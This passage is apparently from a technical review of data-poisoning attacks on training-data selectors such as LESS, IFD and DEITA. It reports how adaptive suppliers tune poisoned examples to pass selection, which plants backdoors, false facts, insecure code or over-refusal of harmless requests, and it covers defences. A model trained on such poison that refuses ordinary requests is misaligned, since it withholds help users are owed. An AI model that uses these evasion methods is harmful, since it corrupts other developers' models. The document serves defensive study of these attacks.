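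Song and colleagues also tested sellers who adapt to the filter. One operator posing as several sellers can submit nearly identical gradients, which MartFL treats as agreement. MartFL accepted 80% of these gradients when the operator had to estimate the centre of the honest gradients, and 98% when it knew the centre exactly. Similarity between submissions can't help them get selected under LESS, but it might under G2IS.

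In two runs, a single seller who learned only whether the broker had accepted each submission took between 11 and 20 rounds to reach an acceptance rate of about 60% under MartFL. FLTrust accepted the same seller from the first round. A supplier of instruction data would need similar feedback over many rounds, and wouldn't get it from an owner who doesn't reveal which examples were selected.

The buyer can also cheat by altering the reference gradient. In a hypothetical case, seller A has the gradient (0.9, 0.4) and seller B has (0.7, −0.7).

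| Reference gradient | Cosine with A | Cosine with B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: (1, 0) | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Altered: (1, −1) | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The ranking reverses even though the sellers' gradients stay the same. In the experiments, a dishonest buyer got FLTrust to accept a favoured seller every time, while acceptance of honest sellers fell to between 40% and 70%. MartFL was unaffected because its decisions depend on distances between sellers.

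This result applies to LESS more directly than the sellers' attacks do, because altering the reference gradient has the same effect as tampering with the target set.

### Seeking out the model's uncertainty

Active learning reduces the amount of data that people have to label. The owner starts with a pool of unlabelled examples, selects those for which the model's predictions are least certain, and sends them to human annotators. One measure of uncertainty is entropy:

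H(x) = −Σ p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the probability the model assigns to class c. A prediction split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, and one split 99% to 1% has an entropy of 0.06.

Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, tested an attacker who has full access to the current model and can alter some images before they enter the pool, but can't change the labels. The attacker aims to plant a backdoor that makes the model assign a chosen class to any image with a faint added pattern.

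In the CIFAR-10 tests below, poison made up 0.5% of the pool, and the owner selected 1% of the pool in each of ten rounds. The table shows the first-round survival rate by the number of steps the attacker used to raise the entropy of the poisoned images.

| Selection rule | No optimisation | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Highest entropy | 5.8% | 46.0% | 71.4% | 80.8% |
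| Lowest top probability | 7.2% | 49.0% | 72.4% | 88.6% |
| Smallest gap between the top two classes | 6.2% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 25.6% |

With a budget of 1% and a survival rate of 80.8%, E is about 81 out of a possible 100. In a pool of 10,000 images with 50 poisoned, about 40 of the poisoned images would be among the 100 selected.

The attacker optimised the poisoned images only for entropy, but the other two uncertainty rules also selected them disproportionately often. Even the least affected rule selected them about 25 times as often as expected by chance. Optimising against one selector can therefore help an attacker against a related one.

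Without any optimisation, entropy selection picked 85.2% of the poisoned images in the first round on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, but none on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images.

The attack worked only against the exact model the attacker had prepared it for. On CIFAR-10, nine more rounds raised the survival rate under entropy selection only from 80.8% to 81.0%, although the owner selected another 9% of the pool. Zhi and colleagues suggest that training after the first round changed the model enough to make it less uncertain about the remaining poisoned images. When the owner's model had a different architecture or different random starting values, the survival rate fell to about the level of random selection. Preparing the images on several models at once didn't help.

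The Shadow Attack on data attribution, by contrast, worked on networks the attacker had never seen. One possible explanation is that models disagree about which images are uncertain but agree more on which examples help with a task. If so, replicas of LESS should work better than replicas of an entropy selector, but neither study tested this. A supplier facing LESS won't have the owner's warm-up checkpoints, so the 81% survival rate assumes more access than most suppliers would have. Unlike that supplier, an attacker in active learning has no target set to guess.

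Surviving selection didn't guarantee a working backdoor. In one comparison with twice as much poison, attacks using the trigger pattern from the table succeeded only about 10% of the time, even when Zhi and colleagues put every poisoned image into training. With a different pattern and 0.5% poison on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 43.7% of the time under optimised entropy selection and 16.4% under random selection. The rate was 46.0% when all the poison was included from the start, so with that pattern the attack depended mostly on getting the poison selected.

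### Uncertainty as a defence against ordinary poison

Selecting uncertain examples can also remove poison. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) uses this approach to defend image classifiers. It builds a coreset, a small subset that stands in for the full dataset, by favouring images the model is uncertain about. Models tend to learn a backdoor quickly, so their predictions on poisoned images soon become confident and the selection rule leaves those images out.

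Zhao and Wressnegger compared several criteria on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned. They computed some scores at a single epoch and summed others over training.

| Criterion | Effect on poison |
|---|---|
| Entropy added up over epochs | Almost none left |
| Gap between the top two classes, added up over epochs | Almost none left |
| Top probability, added up over epochs | Much of it left |
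| Any of these three at a single epoch | Unstable, from very little to a large amount |
| EL2N, the accumulated distance between predicted probabilities and the correct label | Some left, attack success of 2% to 6% |
| k-Center Greedy, which spreads the selection across the whole dataset | Poison not excluded |

Scores from a single epoch were unreliable because they depended on the moment of measurement. The problem grew towards the end of training, when the model had become confident about clean images as well. Cumulative entropy avoids this by scaling the scores within each epoch and then averaging them:

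score(x) = (1/T) × Σ scaled H_t(x)

T is the number of epochs. Scaling sets the lowest entropy in each epoch to 0 and the highest to 1. An image scores highly only if its predictions stay uncertain for much of training. Coverage rules such as k-Center Greedy work against the defence because they select images to cover the dataset, which includes the poisoned images.

Cumulative entropy alone was not enough against the stealthiest attacks, so the complete defence adds a warm-up period and a step that makes the model less confident about images that are already uncertain. In tests with eight attacks, it kept 54% to 58% of the data, and 0% to 0.54% of the selected subset was poisoned. The 0.54% figure corresponds to an E of about 0.11. Attack success fell from at least 95% to between 0.8% and 5.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy. In their conference slides, Zhao and Wressnegger argue that the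 defence is more robust because it doesn't try to recover every clean image.

Even at an E of 0.11, roughly 150 poisoned images remained in the subset. They had little effect on the image classifier, but the same number of poisoned examples could be harmful in instruction tuning. Souly and colleagues installed backdoors in language models with fewer than 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples.

LESS wouldn't detect confident predictions in the same way. Confident predictions usually produce short gradients, but cosine similarity ignores gradient length, and the warm-up model trains on few of the poisoned examples before it ranks them.

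Entropy selection gave an E near zero in the coreset study and about 81 in the active-learning study. Much of the difference comes from the attacker. The eight attacks on coreset selection came from earlier research and did not aim for high entropy, while the active-learning attacker optimised for it directly. The coreset model had also already trained on the trigger when it scored the images, and the active-learning model had not. A selector that removes ordinary poison may therefore still concentrate poison from a supplier who adapts to it.

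### Harmful examples that pass quality filters

Many developers filter training data by text quality. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well such filters remove examples that weaken a chat model's safety training. In their main tests, they mixed 100 harmful examples with 1,900 ordinary ones from Dolly. They then scored the mixture with DataMan, a language model that rates text quality, and discarded the lowest-scoring part.

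Some of the harmful examples were openly harmful requests with compliant answers. Others were ordinary, benign-looking Dolly examples that the methods of He and colleagues or Guan and colleagues had ranked as the most damaging to safety. Li and colleagues tested each set of 100 separately. The table shows how many examples from each set remained.

| Share of data discarded | Openly harmful | Benign-looking, method of He and colleagues | Benign-looking, method of Guan and colleagues |
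|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 95 | 98 |
| 30% | 6 | 88 | 83 |
| 50% | 6 | 88 | 83 |
| 70% | 6 | 88 | 83 |
| 90% | 0 | 32 | 39 |

The filter removed most openly harmful examples early. A separate moderation model labelled 87 of the 100 openly harmful examples as unsafe, but none of the benign-looking ones.

To measure the harm, Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the remaining data and had GPT-4o-mini rate its answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. With no filter, the model trained with the openly harmful examples averaged 4.42. Discarding 10% of the data removed 70 of those examples, but the average fell only to 3.92. Discarding 30% removed all but six and brought the average down to 2.50, close to the 2.28 for clean data at the same setting.

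The strictest filter, which discards 90% of the data, affected the benign-looking examples differently. It kept 32% and 39% of them, and dividing by the 10% budget gives an E of 3.2 and 3.9. The filter raised their share of the data, but they did limited damage once mixed with other data. After filtering, the models scored 1.89 and 2.05, compared with 1.65 for clean data. Before filtering, the scores were 2.35 and 2.51, compared with 2.25 for clean data.

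Benign-looking examples overlap with good data because they are well-written answers to ordinary questions. The quality scorer rates their text, so it can miss the damage caused by how training on them changes the model's parameters. Li and colleagues compared examples layer by layer and found that the gradients of some high-quality examples resembled those of openly harmful ones, particularly in the model's lower and middle layers.

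They also prove that some overlap is unavoidable if an attacker can alter clean examples without changing their scores much. If no alteration changes a score by more than δ, then for any cut-off τ,

P(altered example scores at least τ) ≥ P(clean example scores at least τ + δ)

If the cut-off is 4, alterations change the score by at most 0.5, and 40% of the clean examples score 4.5 or higher, then at least 40% of the altered examples pass. The owner can lower this guaranteed minimum only by raising the cut-off, which also discards more good data.

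The proof doesn't depend on what the score measures, so the inequality also applies to LESS. A supplier could start with clean examples that match the target well and alter them without reducing their alignment much. The proof doesn't show that such small changes can teach the model a payload, and the supplier would still have to guess the target set.

Li and colleagues also tested harmful examples optimised for quality scores. More than 90% of these examples survived when the filter discarded 90% of the data, and they still weakened the safety of all three models tested. Public quality scorers make such examples easier to prepare because the attacker does not have to guess a target set. Ren and colleagues tested adaptive suppliers against IFD and DEITA as well as LESS.

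## Testing LESS against an adaptive data supplier, October 2026

In October 2026, Ren and colleagues published what they describe as the first systematic study of suppliers who adapt poisoned examples to instruction-data selectors, including LESS. Their supplier writes several variants of each poisoned example, all carrying the payload, and submits the one that a replica of the selector scores highest. They call this utility-hijacking because it exploits the selector's estimate of how useful an example is, without changing the selector. LESS increased the concentration of one payload they tried and removed nearly all of another.

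### What LESS selected

The payload that got through was over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. Poison made up about 9% to 10% of the pool, and LESS kept the top 15%. Ren and colleagues compared adapted poison with a non-adaptive version based on the refusal attack from *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*. The survival rates in the table are calculated from E and the budget.

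| Poisoned examples | E, Qwen2.5-7B | Survival rate | E, Llama-3-8B | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not adapted | 1.85 | 28% | 1.93 | 29% |
| Adapted | 5.18 | 78% | 5.67 | 85% |

LESS selected even unadapted poisoned examples almost twice as often as chance would predict. Adaptation nearly tripled E on both models. At an E of 5.18, refusals made up about half of the selected subset.

After training on the adapted poison that LESS selected, the model refused 19% of harmless test requests. When Ren and colleagues instead used a random subset of the same size from the same pool, E fell to 1.11 and the refusal rate to 1%, so the difference came from which examples each procedure kept. An E of 1.11 is close to what chance produces. In a pool of 5,500 examples with 500 poisoned, the size of their false-fact pool, a random draw of 15% typically gives an E within about 0.1 of 1.

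The result for false facts was the reverse. LESS had an E of 0.09, which in a pool of that size means it selected about 7 of the 500 poisoned examples, compared with 75 for random choice.

The study did not test its third payload, insecure code, on LESS. The evidence on LESS and adaptive suppliers therefore covers two payloads. LESS concentrated one of them, in tests on two models, and almost eliminated the other.

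### The supplier's task and the owner's pipeline

The owner in these experiments fine-tunes with LoRA on only the selected examples. The owner treats the selector as a filter for useful data and doesn't know that a supplier has adapted to it. The study doesn't cover selectors whose workings are entirely private, selectors hardened for safety, or suppliers who learn over many rounds which of their submissions the owner accepted.

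The supplier's poisoned examples must score well enough to be selected and still teach the payload afterwards, but these requirements conflict. Ren and colleagues observe that optimising an example for its score tends to remove the harmful content, while keeping that content lowers the score. Their supplier therefore fixes the payload and searches only among variants that contain it. It looks for an example whose gradient has a large enough component along the target direction, and doesn't try to strengthen the payload component.

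They tested three payloads:

- Over-refusal makes the model less helpful. A language model judged whether each answer to a harmless request was a full or partial refusal, and both counted.
- False facts make it less truthful. The main measure was accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.
- Insecure code makes it less safe for programmers. The examples contained one of three weaknesses (command injection, faulty checks of a server's identity, and unsafe loading of stored data), and a rule-based detector looked for the same weaknesses in the trained model's code.

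The six selectors were LESS, BIDS, IFD, DEITA, AlpaGasus and InsTag, which tags instructions and favours variety among the tags. Only LESS and BIDS use gradients, and the paper doesn't give separate results for BIDS in its text or tables. The trained models ranged from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-32B.

The clean data for the main experiments came from Alpaca-GPT4, which pairs the Alpaca instructions with answers written by GPT-4. The pools were small, with 5,500 examples for false facts and 1,488 for insecure code. Xia and colleagues used about 270,000 candidates when they introduced LESS and kept 5% of them, while this study kept 15%.

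### Calculating enrichment from survival rates

Ren and colleagues express E through the survival rates of poisoned and clean examples, in an identity they call CREST. Let N be the number of candidates, r the poisoned share of the pool, S_p the survival rate of poisoned examples and S_c that of clean ones. The selector keeps r N S_p poisoned examples and (1 − r) N S_c clean ones. Together they fill the budget of bN examples, so

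b = r S_p + (1 − r) S_c

The poisoned share of the selected subset is r S_p / b. Dividing it by the poisoned share of the pool, r, gives

E = S_p / b = S_p / (r S_p + (1 − r) S_c)

At a budget of 15%, E can't exceed 1 / 0.15, or 6.67. An E of 5.18 is 78% of that ceiling, so it corresponds to a survival rate of 78%. The poisoned share of the pool also limits E, because a subset can't be more than 100% poison. If poison makes up 10% of the pool, E can't exceed 10 however small the budget is.

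The same identity gives the survival rate of the clean examples. Taking r as 10% for the LESS result on Qwen2.5-7B,

S_c = (0.15 − 0.10 × 0.777) / 0.90 ≈ 0.08

LESS kept about 78% of the poisoned examples and 8% of the clean ones, so a poisoned example was nearly ten times as likely to be kept. E is lower than this ratio because it compares the poisoned examples with the whole pool, which includes them. When poison is rare and the two survival rates aren't too far apart, E is close to S_p / S_c. Ren and colleagues found that this approximation was off by a median of 22% at the poison rates in their experiments. In the LESS example, it would give 9.7 instead of 5.18.

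The insecure-code pool allows a check with exact counts. It held 1,488 examples, 93 of them poisoned, and the owner kept 223. DEITA selected all 93 poisoned examples and 130 of the 1,395 clean ones:

r = 93 / 1,488 = 0.0625

S_p = 93 / 93 = 1

S_c = 130 / 1,395 = 0.0932

E = 1 / (0.0625 × 1 + 0.9375 × 0.0932) = 1 / 0.1499 = 6.67

Computing E from its definition gives the same answer, since poison made up 41.7% of the subset and 6.25% of the pool, and 41.7 / 6.25 = 6.67. DEITA's E reached the ceiling, while IFD selected none of the 93 poisoned examples from the same pool, so its E was 0.

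CREST is true by definition for every selector and pool, and Ren and colleagues don't claim that it predicts anything the owner hasn't already measured. It is useful because it reduces the question to how many poisoned and clean examples pass the cutoff. Average scores matter only through their effect on those counts, so a payload whose examples mostly score badly can still have an E above 1 if enough of them pass the cutoff.

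### How LESS compares with IFD and DEITA

For over-refusal on Qwen2.5-7B, Ren and colleagues report E before and after adaptation for three selectors. They don't say which model had the 19% refusal rate under LESS.

| Selector | E, not adapted | E, adapted | Refusal rate after training on adapted poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | 1.85 | 5.18 | 19% |
| IFD | 1.21 | 6.07 | 94% |
| DEITA | 0.27 | 0.93 | 1% |

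Adapting the poison raised E under all three selection methods. DEITA did best because it ranked refusals so low to begin with, but its E still more than tripled. LESS favoured unadapted poison the most of the three.

IFD may be vulnerable to refusals because it scores examples by a ratio of losses, which is high when the instruction does little to make the response more predictable. A generic refusal fits almost any instruction, so its ratio tends to be high. For example, a refusal whose loss is 2.0 without the instruction and 1.8 with it has a ratio of 0.90, so it ranks above a specific answer whose loss drops from 2.4 to 1.2, a ratio of 0.50. Li and colleagues discard examples with a ratio above 1 because they consider the response mismatched to its instruction, but a refusal that mentions the request can stay just under that limit. This explanation doesn't apply to LESS, which would rank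 the same refusal by its gradient and the target set.

The refusal rates are harder to explain. Poison made up about half of the subset under LESS and between 55% and 61% under IFD, yet the models refused 19% of requests under LESS and 94% under IFD. The difference in poisoned share seems too small to account for that. The two selectors kept different clean examples, and some of those may have counteracted the refusals better than others. The poisoned examples may also have differed in strength. A variant with a gradient close to that of a useful target task has less room for a payload component, so raising the LESS score may have weakened the payload. Ren and colleagues don't give a refusal rate for the unadapted poison under LESS, which would have helped to test this.

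The numbers agree better at the low end. Random selection and DEITA both produced subsets with roughly 10% poison, and the models trained on them both refused 1% of the requests.

DEITA was far less safe with the other payloads. The false facts it selected lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points for those AlpaGasus selected. In the insecure code experiment, Qwen3-32B models trained on DEITA's selection wrote vulnerable code in 56, 56 and 41 of 90 test cases across three runs, while models trained on clean data did so in none. Ren and colleagues trained the models on DEITA's selection before narrowing the code experiment to three weaknesses, so the training subset was not exactly the one with 93 poisoned examples among 223.

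None of these effects showed up clearly in general benchmarks. The model that refused 94% of harmless requests scored 73.0 on the capability test, compared with 73.2 for the clean model. In the false-fact experiments, MMLU scores changed by about one point at most. The code models' average score on HumanEval, which tests whether generated programs work, fell by 0.4 points. An owner who checks only benchmark scores after training would probably miss the attack.

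### Measuring poison in the upper tail

A selector's decision depends only on the top of its ranking, so Ren and colleagues propose a statistic for that part of the ranking. Their statistic, q_f(15%), is the share of poisoned examples that score above the cutoff for the top 15% of clean examples. Computing it requires one scoring pass and no training, but the owner has to know which examples are poisoned.

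Their evidence for it is six combinations of payload and selector. The last column is calculated from E.

| Payload | Selector | q_f(15%) | E | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | DEITA | 59.6% | 3.59 | 54% |
| False facts | IFD | 62.4% | 3.63 | 54% |
| False facts | AlpaGasus | 0% | 0.17 | 3% |
| False facts | LESS | 0.8% | 0.09 | 1% |
| Insecure code | DEITA | 100% | 6.67 | 100% |
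| Insecure code | IFD | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The statistic is at least 59.6% wherever E is above 1 and at most 0.8% wherever it is below, with nothing in between.

q_f differs slightly from the survival rate because the two use different cutoffs. In the false-fact pool, the top 15% of the 5,000 clean examples is 750 examples, while the budget for the whole pool is 825. Under LESS, only about 4 of the 500 poisoned examples scored above the clean cutoff. To fill its remaining places, the selector went slightly further down the ranking and picked up about 3 more. When many poisoned examples rank near the top, they take places from clean examples, so the real cutoff rises above the clean one and fewer poisoned examples survive than q_f suggests.

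The clean separation is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are only six cases and both q_f and E count poisoned examples near the top of the same ranking. A large value of one therefore almost guarantees a large value of the other. A borderline combination, such as one where 15% to 20% of the poison passes the clean cutoff, would be a better test. The six cases also leave out over-refusal, the one payload that LESS concentrated, so the statistic has no published value for it. An owner can't compute the statistic for a payload nobody has thought of, since it requires labelled examples of the poison. It is best understood as a low-compute way to try a known payload on a selector before training a model.

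### Smaller budgets and rarer poison

Enrichment usually falls as the budget grows. Ren and colleagues varied the budget from 10% to 40% for three combinations in which the selector concentrated poison. In all three, the rank correlation between budget and E was −0.85 or stronger.

Part of this follows from E's ceiling of 1/b. DEITA had already selected all 93 insecure-code examples at a budget of 15%, so it must still select all 93 at 40%. E falls from 6.67 to 2.5, although the same poisoned examples reach training. The larger subset contains more clean data, so the poisoned share drops from 42% to 16%.

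Raising the budget lowers the score cutoff and lets in a new band of candidates. Their proof shows that E can't rise as long as poison is no more common in that band than among the examples already selected. This condition holds if poison becomes steadily more common relative to clean data as scores increase. At budgets between 2% and 10%, the condition sometimes failed in their finite pools, and E rose slightly as the budget increased.

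These small reversals matter for LESS because its usual budget of 5% lies in that range, although the experiments with LESS used 15%. If the adapted refusals were spread evenly through the top 15%, cutting the budget to 5% would leave E at 5.18. If they clustered at the very top, they could fill the whole subset. Counts for the top 5% would show how many of the refusals fall there, but Ren and colleagues don't report them for LESS.

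Rarer poison produced a higher E in tests with false facts, IFD and a 5% budget. The survival rates and shares below are calculated from the results of these tests.

| Poisoned share of the pool | E | Survival rate | Poisoned share of the subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.04 | 35% | 70% |
| 1% | 10.78 | 54% | 11% |
| 0.5% | 12.81 | 64% | 6% |

Poisoned examples take top-ranked places from one another, so each is more likely to be selected when there are fewer of them. A supplier that contributes only a small part of the pool can therefore still get most of its examples selected. But the poisoned share of the training subset falls as E rises, from 70% to 6% at the highest E in the table. Ren and colleagues trained no models at the lower poisoning rates, and it is unknown whether training on 6% false facts would do noticeable harm.

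With LESS at a 15% budget, making the poison rarer could raise E from 5.18 to at most 6.67. An E above 10 requires a budget below 10%.

IFD also became more vulnerable when a larger, stronger model computed the scores. With the same pool and a 5% budget, E was 2.84 with Qwen3-8B, 5.12 with the 14-billion-parameter model and 7.04 with the 32-billion-parameter model. There is no comparable series for LESS, which has to compute gradients as well as losses.

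### Did selection make the poison more harmful?

The selector may help an adaptive supplier by raising the amount of poison in training and by picking the poisoned examples that do the most damage. The false-fact experiments on Qwen3-32B help separate these effects, though they used IFD rather than LESS as the selector.

Across three runs, training on IFD's selection lowered accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions by 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 7.9). This drop remained statistically significant after correction for twelve tests (p = 0.045). Training on the full pool lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, which was not significant after correction.

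Training on IFD's subset, which had 200 poisoned examples among 825 (24%), did more harm on average than training on the full pool, which had 500 among 5,500 (9%). For backdoors, by contrast, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. False facts have no rare trigger and compete with every truthful answer in the training data, so it makes sense that clean examples would weaken them. But the two conditions also differed in the total amount of training, so concentration may not fully explain the result.

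The control experiment with 200 randomly drawn poisoned examples removes that difference. Both subsets contained 825 examples, including the same 625 clean ones, and multiple-choice accuracy after training was identical. When the models wrote their own answers, 64.1% were truthful after training with the poisoned examples IFD chose and 63.1% after training with the random ones. The reported fractions fit a test of 290 questions, so the gap is three answers. Ren and colleagues conclude that the control shows no harm from IFD's choice beyond the effect of quantity.

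That conclusion shouldn't extend to every payload. The two sets of 200 came from the same 500 poisoned examples, so they should share about 80, which makes a difference between them harder to detect. The control also had only one run per condition. Muhamed and colleagues found that poisoned sets of the same size could differ widely in their effect, but they studied backdoors and used few examples. Such differences may largely average out with 200 examples and a payload that needs no trigger.

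There is no equivalent control for LESS. In the over-refusal experiment, random selection changed how many poisoned examples were included as well as which ones. The drop from 19% to 1% shows that selecting by LESS made the attack work, but not whether 400 refusals chosen at random would have had as large an effect as 400 that LESS ranked highly.

A further control supports the idea that the false content itself caused the damage. When Ren and colleagues replaced the false statements with true ones in the same style, the effect changed sign.

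Across the six selectors, a higher E went with a larger loss of truthfulness. The rank correlation was −0.77 for multiple-choice accuracy and −0.89 for written answers. With only six points, a correlation must reach about 0.89 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, so the first falls short and the second is borderline. Ren and colleagues describe the relationship as a trend.

### The unidentified target set

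Neither the paper nor its supplement names the target set that LESS used in these experiments. This is the most serious gap in the evidence on LESS, because a different target set could change both of its results.

The public code from Xia and colleagues includes target sets for MMLU, TyDiQA and BBH, and users have to add any other task themselves, which narrows the possible targets a little. MMLU answers are single letters, and LESS tends to favour short responses. If MMLU was the target, a refusal shorter than an ordinary helpful answer might therefore rank well partly because of its length. If the target consisted of full answers to everyday requests, an E above 5 would be more surprising and more worrying, since refusing should conflict with that task.

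The E of 0.09 for false facts has the same problem. It comes from one unidentified target set, so it can't show whether LESS resists false facts in general. A target set of factual questions with correct answers might push false statements down the ranking, while a set of reasoning problems might not affect their rank.

It is also unclear whether the false facts were adapted to LESS. Ren and colleagues describe the pool as fixed, and they don't report using LESS scores to choose a new set of variants. If the supplier had optimised the examples for another selector, the result would show only that this adaptation doesn't carry over to LESS, not that a supplier who aimed at LESS would fail. They compared adapted and unadapted poison only for over-refusal, so how much adaptation contributed to the false-fact and code results is also unknown.

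Readers can try to resolve these points using the paper's release, which contains 182 files, including the selection code, frozen configurations, score tables and the 500 over-refusal examples for Qwen2.5-7B. The code and configurations that produced the LESS scores should identify the target set. The Llama-3-8B result may be harder to reproduce, because the archive lacks some of the pools generated for models other than Qwen.

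### How exact a replica has to be

The experiments let the supplier score variants with the selector itself or a faithful replica. That may be realistic for DEITA or AlpaGasus, since the same public scorer works on any pool. A faithful replica of LESS, however, requires the owner's target set and warm-up checkpoints similar to the owner's. Ren and colleagues report no LESS experiment in which the supplier had to guess either one.

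Their successful transfer test used IFD. At a budget of 5%, false facts that the supplier chose with an 8-billion-parameter model reached an E of 7.07 when the owner's model had 32 billion parameters. Li and colleagues cite later work in which weak and strong models gave consistent IFD scores, which would explain why a small replica is enough. Gradient rankings may transfer less well between models, given how differently LESS and LESSER chose examples even when both used the same model.

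*Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026), a study of how to reduce the compute needed for LESS-style selection, provides some evidence on small mismatches. It compared rankings based on stored candidate gradients with rankings recomputed 40 training steps later. The rank correlation stayed between 0.952 and 0.991. The top 10% was less stable, and selecting with stored gradients missed 10% to 22% of the examples that a full recomputation selected.

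Those two rankings shared a training history and used up-to-date gradients for the correct target set. A supplier's replica would start from a different warm-up sample and probably a different target set, so its errors should be larger. The supplier also has to rank variants of one example, whose scores may lie close together, whereas a correlation across a whole pool mostly reflects differences between unrelated examples.

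An imperfect replica would still help the supplier if it picked the better variant more often than not. In the LESS results for Qwen2.5-7B, survival was 78% with a faithful replica and 28% for unadapted poison, which gives a rough range. A replica with no predictive value would leave the supplier choosing variants at random, which should bring survival back towards 28%. The lower figure is approximate because Ren and colleagues describe the unadapted poison both as the same poison without the final choice of variants and as the earlier refusal attack. If it was the earlier attack, some of the gain may come from how the supplier wrote the new examples and not from the replica's scores.

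*Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* also found that choosing the examples with the highest influence scores could fill the whole subset from a single data source. On GSM8K, the resulting model scored 13 points below one trained on a random selection. This happened without an attacker, but a supplier's poisoned examples resemble one another much as the examples in one dataset do. The same tendency may help explain why refusals took up half of LESS's selection.

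### How firm the results are

The over-refusal figures for Qwen2.5-7B are averages of three runs, while those for Llama-3-8B come from one. In one of the Qwen runs, E under LESS was 5.45, so the other two must have averaged about 5.05. This difference is small compared with the rise from 1.85, so chance is unlikely to explain the effect of adaptation in this set-up. However, Ren and colleagues give no confidence interval for the effect.

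They measured refusals with a hosted language model but didn't record its exact version. They checked its verdicts against human judgements on 400 answers and found close agreement, with a precision of 0.966 and a recall of 0.983. The raw human judgements are not in the release. These gaps affect the 19% refusal rate but not E, which depends only on which examples were selected and which were poisoned.

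No independent replication or published reply is known as of early October 2026. A useful replication would repeat the over-refusal test with several named target sets, the usual 5% budget and a supplier who doesn't have the owner's target examples. It would also tailor the false-fact and insecure-code examples to LESS. Ren and colleagues tested a defence, CONCERT, which keeps only examples that two dissimilar selectors both rank highly, but they evaluated it on pools where the attack targeted DEITA.

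## Defences for the selection step

Most methods that could keep poisoned examples out of a selected subset were developed for other problems, such as altered training images, backdoors and the loss of safety training. The exception is CONCERT, from October 2026, which was designed with an adaptive supplier in mind. An owner could use some of the other methods to clean the candidate pool before running LESS, but their results come from pipelines that didn't use LESS to choose the training data.

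### Dropping isolated gradients

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) studied attacks on image classifiers like that of Geiping and colleagues, in which altered images imitate the gradient of a mislabelled target image. When a network was trained from scratch, about 8% of 500 poisoned images were enough for the attack to succeed. When only the last layer of an existing network was retrained, around 90% of the images were effective.

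During training, the gradients of these effective images move away from those of their class. Each one starts from a different clean image and approaches the target along its own path, so for a time it resembles neither its class nor the other effective images. The defence, EPIC, searches for these isolated examples. After a warm-up period, it picks representative examples, called medoids, from each class that together lie as close as possible to the rest of the class in gradient space. It assigns every example to its nearest medoid, drops medoids with no other examples assigned to them, and repeats this every few epochs.

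On CIFAR-10, the attack by Geiping and colleagues succeeded in 45% of trials without a defence. EPIC with 10% of the data as medoids lowered that rate to 2.3%, but test accuracy fell from 94.95% to 92.5% and training time rose from 1 hour 18 minutes to 1 hour 50 minutes. With 30% as medoids, the attack succeeded in 0.7% of trials and accuracy fell to about 87%. EPIC also reduced the success rate of a backdoor attack from 78.5% to 11.6%.

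Poisoned examples that blend with the owner's target task may not have isolated gradients. In the earlier invented example, each gradient has a component of 0.30 along the target direction and 0.95 outside it. Two poisoned examples with the same payload share both components, so the cosine between their gradients is close to 1. Two clean examples share only the target component, so their cosine is about 0.09, and a filter that removes isolated gradients would drop them first.

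Real poisoned examples would vary more than that. Still, Yang and colleagues say that an informed attacker would have to create clusters of effective poison to get past EPIC. They expected this to be impractical for altered images, and left one approach, choosing better starting images, for future work. A supplier who submits hundreds of refusals may produce such a cluster without trying. EPIC also needs a warm-up before it works, which lasted at least 10 epochs in training runs of 40 or 200, while Ren and colleagues fine-tuned their language models for three epochs.

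### Building safety into the selector

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, train a selector with the help of a separate dataset of safe examples. The selector gives each candidate z_i a weight w_i, and training adjusts the weights to solve a problem with two levels:

minimise over w: average loss of θ*(w) on the safe dataset

where θ*(w) minimises Σ w_i ℓ(z_i; θ)

The inner problem fine-tunes a model on the weighted candidates, and the outer one measures how well that model fits the safe data. Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model after every change to the weights. SEAL instead trains two models side by side, one on the weighted candidates and the other on both the candidates and the safe data. If a candidate's loss is 1.2 under the first model and 1.9 under the second, learning the safe data has made that candidate harder to fit, so SEAL lowers its weight. Most of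 the experiments used a less compute-intensive version that keeps only the second model.

In the main tests, the pool held 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 potentially unsafe ones, and the owner kept 80%. Each trained model then answered harmful requests, and GPT-4 compared its answers with those of a model trained on the whole pool. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-4 rated the SEAL model's answers better 69.3% of the time, versus 56.3% for the model trained on a random selection.

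That advantage depended on the share of examples kept. With another model, Merlinite-7B, SEAL raised the average win rate on two safety tests by 16 to 19 points when it kept 80% of the examples, while random selection raised it by 5. At 20%, SEAL gained about 14 points and random selection 15. Random selection may have done better at 20% because a model trained on fewer examples loses less of its original safety training. LESS usually keeps 5%, and at that size SEAL might improve little on random selection. Training the selector took 14 to 20 hours, compared with 16 hours for fine-tuning on the whole pool, though an owner can reuse the resulting ranking.

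Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, propose a much faster method, LARF, which needs no gradients. It first finds the layer that most affects refusals, by making each layer's weights 10% or 20% larger or smaller and counting how often the model then refuses harmless requests. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this was layer 13. LARF then compares each candidate's internal representation at that layer with the averages for two reference sets, one of harmful answers and one of refusals to the same requests:

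score = cosine with harmful answers − cosine with refusals

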